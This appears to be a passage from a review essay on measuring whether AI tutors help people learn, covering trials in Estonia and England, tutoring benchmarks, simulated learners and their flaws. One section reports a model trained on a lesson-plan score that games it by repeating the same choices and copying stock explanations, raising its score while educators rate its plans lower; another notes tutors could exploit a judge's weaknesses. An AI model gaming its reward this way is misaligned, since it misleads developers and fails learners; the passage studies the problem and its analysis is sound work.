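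The combined average would also be misleading if rounds with disappointing results went unpublished. Accelerate, an American organisation, sets a good example: it commissioned independent evaluations of classroom AI tools during the 2025–26 school year and has promised to publish a summary of each, whatever the result (*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test*, 2026).

OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company announced in March 2026 after its trial of study mode, follows the same learners for months instead of recruiting new ones. Software picks out moments of learning in anonymised ChatGPT conversations, such as a student correcting an error. Automatic graders score whether the student reached the goal and how well the model taught. Other graders track how each student's persistence and planning change over time. Students also take standard tests of memory, creativity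 and critical thinking inside ChatGPT before, during and after the period of use. Developers can change the model's teaching instructions and see how these measures change.

OpenAI's suite could reveal changes that a single session can't, like the growing number of requests for help in the chess trial. But most of its measures describe students while they have the model, so they concern performance and behaviour, not retention. One measure covers how well students remember earlier conversations, but it would count as retention only if students answered without help, which is hard to guarantee in a test taken inside a chatbot. OpenAI is also evaluating its own product. The suite can include exam results where schools supply them, and supervised exams would be the best check on the automatic scores.

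### Estonia and England

OpenAI is testing the suite in Estonia with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The sample is large enough to detect very small effects if researchers assign students individually and the students use the tool. Estonia has also piloted a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026, *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes*).

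The early Estonian figures measure AI use, not learning. Nearly 800 teachers in the national programme, AI Leap, answered a survey in spring 2026, and 95 per cent had used AI in their work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. It also cites a study from early 2024 in which 90 per cent of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. A comparison group in Estonia will therefore consist mostly of students using other chatbots.

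Uptake of the programme has been uneven. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 students and teachers at five schools, reports a wide gap between the schools, with people at some unable to create an account. Low uptake means a trial needs more students. If only half the students use a tool, its average effect on everyone who was offered it is about half as large, and detecting that effect takes four times as many students.

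Three trials planned in England come closer to the design in this section. The Education Endowment Foundation announced them in *EEF launches three landmark studies* in November 2026 and is inviting schools to take part in spring and summer 2027. In the first, the research company Verian will compare Gemini's Guided Learning with the usual mathematics homework support over six weeks. In the second, the Behavioural Insights Team will have Year 10 pupils revise science with a chatbot in standard mode, with a chatbot in guided mode, or without AI, and will test them unaided one to two weeks later.

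The University of Leeds and its partners will run the third trial, in which Year 9 pupils learn biology with or without AI and take a test about three weeks later. The researchers will also examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI, which is relevant to prediction 6. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial has three of the four groups described above and should give the first good evidence on whether a tutor that withholds answers protects retention. None of its announced groups has to try before the AI helps, so testing prediction 3 will require another trial.

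## Can benchmarks and simulated learners replace trials with people?

Benchmarks and simulated learners can't yet replace trials with people, because nobody has shown that they predict what people remember after using a model. Simulated learners, which are language models playing students, often learn too easily and don't forget the way people do. Benchmarks and simulated learners are still useful for checking how a model behaves, such as how often it gives away an answer.

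*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited 88 studies of tutoring with language models and recorded each study's strongest evidence about learners.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A single reply or one part of the system works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching looks good to human or automatic graders | 49 |
| Later behaviour or success on the task | 17 |
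| Learning gains in real people | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues reviewed, only 10 measured learning gains in people, and only one of those met the criterion for transfer or delayed retention. The reviewers warn against reading these counts as failure rates, because many of the other studies weren't meant to measure learning. But even among the 34 studies that reported a learner or task outcome, 24 didn't measure human learning.

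### Scores for replies and conversations

The cheapest tests score one reply at a time. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used one of these, MathTutorBench, to check their own tutor in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. It has nine tasks. Some have a correct answer, such as finding the step where a pupil went wrong. In others, the model being tested writes a teacher's next reply, and a second model trained to judge teaching estimates how often that reply is better than a human teacher's. *StudentBench* describes another test, TutorBench, in which experts write conversations with an imagined student and a language model grades the tutor's response using a separate rubric for each conversation.

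Benchmarks can show that a model good at solving problems is poor at teaching them. But they provide little evidence about retention, partly because most desirable difficulties concern the timing or order of practice. A score for one reply can't show whether the tutor returned to a topic after the pupil had begun to forget it, or let the pupil try before explaining.

Scores for whole conversations can cover some of this. *StudentBench*, for example, automatically checks whether the tutor asked the student to attempt a problem in its first five messages. But an engaging conversation doesn't guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues describe a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

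### Training a tutor on a simulated learner

Researchers can also measure how a simulated learner performs after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this measure to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as a tutor, with Llama-3.1-8B simulating the student. After up to 16 turns of dialogue about a mathematics problem, the student model attempted the same problem several times. A third model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was useful.

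The training used 10,000 problems, with eight conversations on each. It made the tutor more likely to produce replies like those in the conversations with the highest rewards:

reward = share of final attempts that were correct − λ × (1 if any judgement was negative, otherwise 0)

The penalty λ is the amount a tutor's score drops when the judge objects to its teaching. Suppose one tutor dictates the answer, after which the student gets the problem right 90 per cent of the time, but the judge objects. Another tutor gives hints, the student gets it right 50 per cent of the time, and the judge approves. With no penalty, dictating scores 0.9 and hinting scores 0.5. With a λ of 0.75, dictating scores only 0.15. Any λ above 0.4 favours hinting.

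The table shows results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in share of problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11 points | 29% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36 points | 90% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o with tutoring instructions | 33 points | 35% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4 points | 1% |

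Tutors that give away fewer answers generally produce smaller immediate gains. The trade-off wasn't perfectly smooth. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 gave away more solutions than the one trained with λ = 0.75 (18 against 11 per cent), perhaps because training runs vary.

The rise in solving reflects performance more than learning. The student model attempted each problem with its whole discussion of that problem still available, so it could copy any answer the tutor had given. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would be the proper measure and that they hadn't checked their results with real students.

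The simulated student gained very little from LearnLM, but real pupils did well with a supervised LearnLM in Eedi's trial. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the supervision may have helped and the versions of LearnLM may have differed. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated student might have rejected a model that worked well with real pupils.

One safeguard is to test the trained tutor on different simulated students. *PEARL* (2026) did this with two student simulators from earlier projects, and training raised the tutor's average teaching score by 11 points with one and 15 with the other. This makes it less likely that the tutor had learned tricks that work on only one simulator, but it could still have learned tricks that work on language models in general.

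### When a higher score meant worse teaching

A tutor can also improve on a teaching score while its teaching gets worse. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) designed a score for how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. For each of the plan's five activities, the model made five choices, such as how much support to give, with four options for each. The score was the average rating of all 25 choices, each rated from −1 to +1 against facts about the learner.

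Researchers scored plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2,000 invented learners, then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose the options with the highest scores. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees rated Gemini's plans for the 30 lowest-scoring learners and, several weeks later, the trained model's plans for the same learners. The raters also scored eight other plans twice without knowing that these hadn't changed.

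| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score, 30 replaced plans | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Educators' rating out of 5, replaced plans | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' rating out of 5, unchanged plans | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The trained model repeated the same choices in all five activities of every plan because this gave the highest possible score. Suppose the four levels of support score 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 for a learner. Choosing the first level five times gives an average of 0.6, and any variation lowers it. The score was calculated as if the learner knew no more in the fifth activity than in the first, so it didn't reward giving a lot of support at first and less later, as a good tutor might.

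The model also stopped adapting some choices to the learner. It gave all 200 learners in a new set mainly repeated practice, regardless of what they knew. Its score for choosing tasks fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but its overall score rose because it improved on the other four kinds of choice.

The drop in ratings may exaggerate the harm from repetition. The trained model gave generic explanations of its choices, copying 748 of 750 word for word from its training phrases, and educators may have disliked that too. No educator rated plans from Qwen3-32B before training. The score also had no clear relationship with the educators' ratings in the first round, so it may never have measured what they valued. Nobody used any of these plans to teach a real learner.

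The arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because any score that rates activities separately against an unchanging learner and then averages the ratings is highest when the best activity is repeated. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans as if the learner progressed during the lesson, the trained model's advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoided this flaw because their judge read the whole conversation, but a tutor could exploit other weaknesses in a judge.

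### How do simulated learners differ from students?

Simulated learners often display knowledge that the people they represent wouldn't have. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) analysed 130 conversations in which teachers practised with simulated children. Each child's profile listed its knowledge and the mistakes it should make. In 37 to 67 per cent of the departures from these profiles, depending on the lesson, the child used knowledge it shouldn't have had. The researchers chose conversations with at least one departure, so these figures don't show how common the problem is overall.

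The researchers then recreated moments where a simulated child had shown too much knowledge, to see whether the problem recurred. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat played a child learning subtraction, it recurred 62 per cent of the time if the model was given only the teacher's question, and 70 to 90 per cent of the time if the model was also given the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers supplied it. In a science lesson, adding the conversation raised the rate from 22 per cent to between 33 and 47 per cent. Testing with isolated questions can therefore make a simulated child look more realistic than it would be in a lesson. More capable models generally had fewer lapses, but making a model reason for longer didn't reliably help.

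Simulated learners also abandon their misconceptions too readily. Suppose a pupil thinks that 182 − 125 is 63 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Explaining how to borrow from the tens should help this pupil more than advice about some other mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether this was true of simulated students. Each one received relevant feedback, feedback about a different mistake, or only a statement that its answer was wrong. The table shows how often three of the seven models then answered arithmetic problems correctly.

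| Model playing the student | Relevant feedback | Feedback on another mistake | Only told it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |

Do and colleagues summarise selectivity by subtracting the average of the last two columns from the first. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gives 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) ÷ 2 = 0.10; a perfectly selective student would score 1. They conclude that the models respond to any correction by solving the problem again using their own knowledge.

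The test is somewhat harsh. The models received the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to infer which feedback was relevant. Real pupils can also spot a slip after being told only that they are wrong, so a realistic score might be well below 1. But if irrelevant advice helps a simulated learner almost as much as a good explanation, developers can't use that learner to find out which kind of help teaches more. Further training raised the score by as much as 0.56, so developers may be able to fix part of this problem.

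Training simulators on real people's records can make them more realistic. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players. The simulators predicted the player's move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 instructed to imitate the player. They also scored higher on responsiveness to a tutor's guidance (0.91 against 0.72). However, this measure counts how often the simulator switches to the recommended move, so a simulator that always followed the tutor would get a perfect score even if the real player would often have ignored the advice.

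*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses a stricter method, comparing what simulated students write with what real students wrote in the same conversations. According to Adak and colleagues, simulated students in such comparisons still differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, how they respond and how they learn. Teachers also find simulated students unrealistically attentive.

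Attentiveness matters because many real pupils ignore a tutor, as they did with Khanmigo. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) describes a test in which five AI tutors each teach simulated students who are engaged, trying to get answers without working, failing repeatedly, off task, or a mixture of these. Researchers can then see whether the best tutor for engaged students is also the best for the others. The scores come mainly from a language model grading the tutors' replies, so a high score doesn't show that anyone learned.

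### Can a simulated learner forget?

Retention is the hardest outcome to simulate because a language model doesn't forget a lesson gradually. It processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so if the lesson is still there, the model can refer to it during the test, even when told that four weeks have passed. If researchers delete the lesson, the model loses all of it at once.

The Bjorks' theory predicts that people will remember an answer they recalled with effort longer than one they copied from the screen. In a model's conversation, both answers are text and remain equally available, so there is no difference in retention for the theory to predict. Tests on a simulated learner of this kind therefore couldn't distinguish the invented models X and Y, whose effects differed only on the delayed test.

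Such a learner could still show transfer by using the lesson to solve a new kind of problem. Researchers would first have to check that it couldn't solve the problem without the lesson. Even then, transfer isn't automatic. In INT-BENCH, keeping the earlier problem in the simulated student's prompt didn't reliably improve its performance on new problems.

Some designs give the simulated student a separate memory. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes systems that combine records of particular answers with summaries of what the student has learned. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) uses a memory to simulate pupils progressing from grade 1 to grade 5. It reports that some models have trouble suppressing their existing knowledge. This would also hide any forgetting by the simulated pupil.

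*FadeMem* (2026) comes closer to human forgetting, although its designers built it to manage the memory of AI agents and not to simulate students. The strength of each memory falls over time:

strength after *t* days = starting strength × e^(−λ*t*^β)

Here λ sets the speed of forgetting and is lower for more important memories. The exponent β is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones. If λ were 0.1 for both, each would keep 90 per cent of its strength after one day. After 30 days, the long-term memory would keep 22 per cent and the short-term one only 0.3 per cent. Using a memory strengthens it, and weaker memories gain more, much as in the Bjorks' theory.

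*Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) tries a simpler method, a prompt that makes a model give older evidence less weight, much as human memory does. The prompt is meant to improve reasoning over long tasks, so the paper doesn't test what a student would retain either.

Adding forgetting to simulated learners can also make the results circular. If a programmer writes a rule that easily acquired memories fade faster, the simulated learner will confirm prediction 4 whatever real people do. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a report on an AI tutoring system for university courses, acknowledges a similar problem. The system estimated its simulated learners' mental load using the same family of formulae that had generated those learners.

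To avoid this, the rules for forgetting would have to come from human data. Knowledge tracing methods, which estimate what students know from their past answers, are a starting point, and some recent versions include forgetting. But a simulator would also need to reproduce how forgetting depends on the kind of AI help. Researchers can learn that only from delayed tests of people who received different kinds of help, and few such tests exist.

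### Do teaching scores track learning in StudentBench?

*StudentBench* offers a rare chance to compare teaching scores with human results for the same models. The researchers checked each tutoring conversation for six features, such as asking the student to explain something or to try a problem early on. The table's second column shows the share of sessions with each feature, averaged across the six. The third shows how many percentage points students gained between the two GRE tests, adjusted for their starting scores.

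| Tutor | Teaching features present | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 86% | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 |
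| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between teaching score and learning gain is −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Opus 5 ranked first for teaching score but tenth for learning gain. Human tutors had the lowest teaching score but a higher average gain than most of the models. However, the human tutors spoke to students while the models typed, which affects how often the checks detect a feature.

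The teaching features may still matter, because with only 12 tutors the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The gains also hardly differed between tutors. Their standard deviation was 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. Since the differences were mostly noise, even a perfect measure of teaching would predict them poorly.

Students disputed fewer answers from the models whose practice problems experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77). This supports using experts to check the quality of teaching material, but it isn't evidence that people learned more from the material experts preferred.

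Students' behaviour may also matter in ways that a rubric misses. In the Quantitative section, students whose tutor took ten seconds longer to reply sent about five fewer messages. Students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right tended to have larger gains. These are only associations, but simulated students don't get bored waiting for a reply, so tests with them could miss any effect of slow replies.

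### What would validate a cheap test?

A benchmark or simulated-learner test would be a good substitute for human trials if it ranked AI tutors in the same order as delayed tests of people. To check this, researchers could run the substitute test on a range of tutors and publish the ranking before a human trial of the same tutors ends. The tutors should differ more than those in *StudentBench* and include some that hand over answers. Otherwise, there may be no real differences to predict.

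With 12 tutors, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.59 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between any two of them would take a human trial of about 4,700 people. A trial that large could be worth its cost if developers could then use the cheap test to screen many later models.

Researchers could first check simulated learners against existing results. A simulated learner meant for studying retention should score higher after rereading than after practising recall when tested five minutes later, but lower when tested two days later, as Roediger and Karpicke's students did. Using GPT Base should also raise its practice scores but lower its exam scores, as it did for the Turkish pupils. Failing these checks would be strong evidence against the simulator, but passing them would be weaker evidence for it, because language models have probably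 been trained on descriptions of both experiments and could reproduce the results from memory. The trials planned in England for 2027 would be a fairer check if developers published their simulators' predictions beforehand.

A benchmark or simulated-learner test that passed its first check would need checking again once developers began training tutors on it. The lesson-plan experiment shows how training on a score can produce behaviour that its designers had not seen. The second check would be another human trial, comparing a tutor before and after training on the score, with students taking an unaided test several weeks later.
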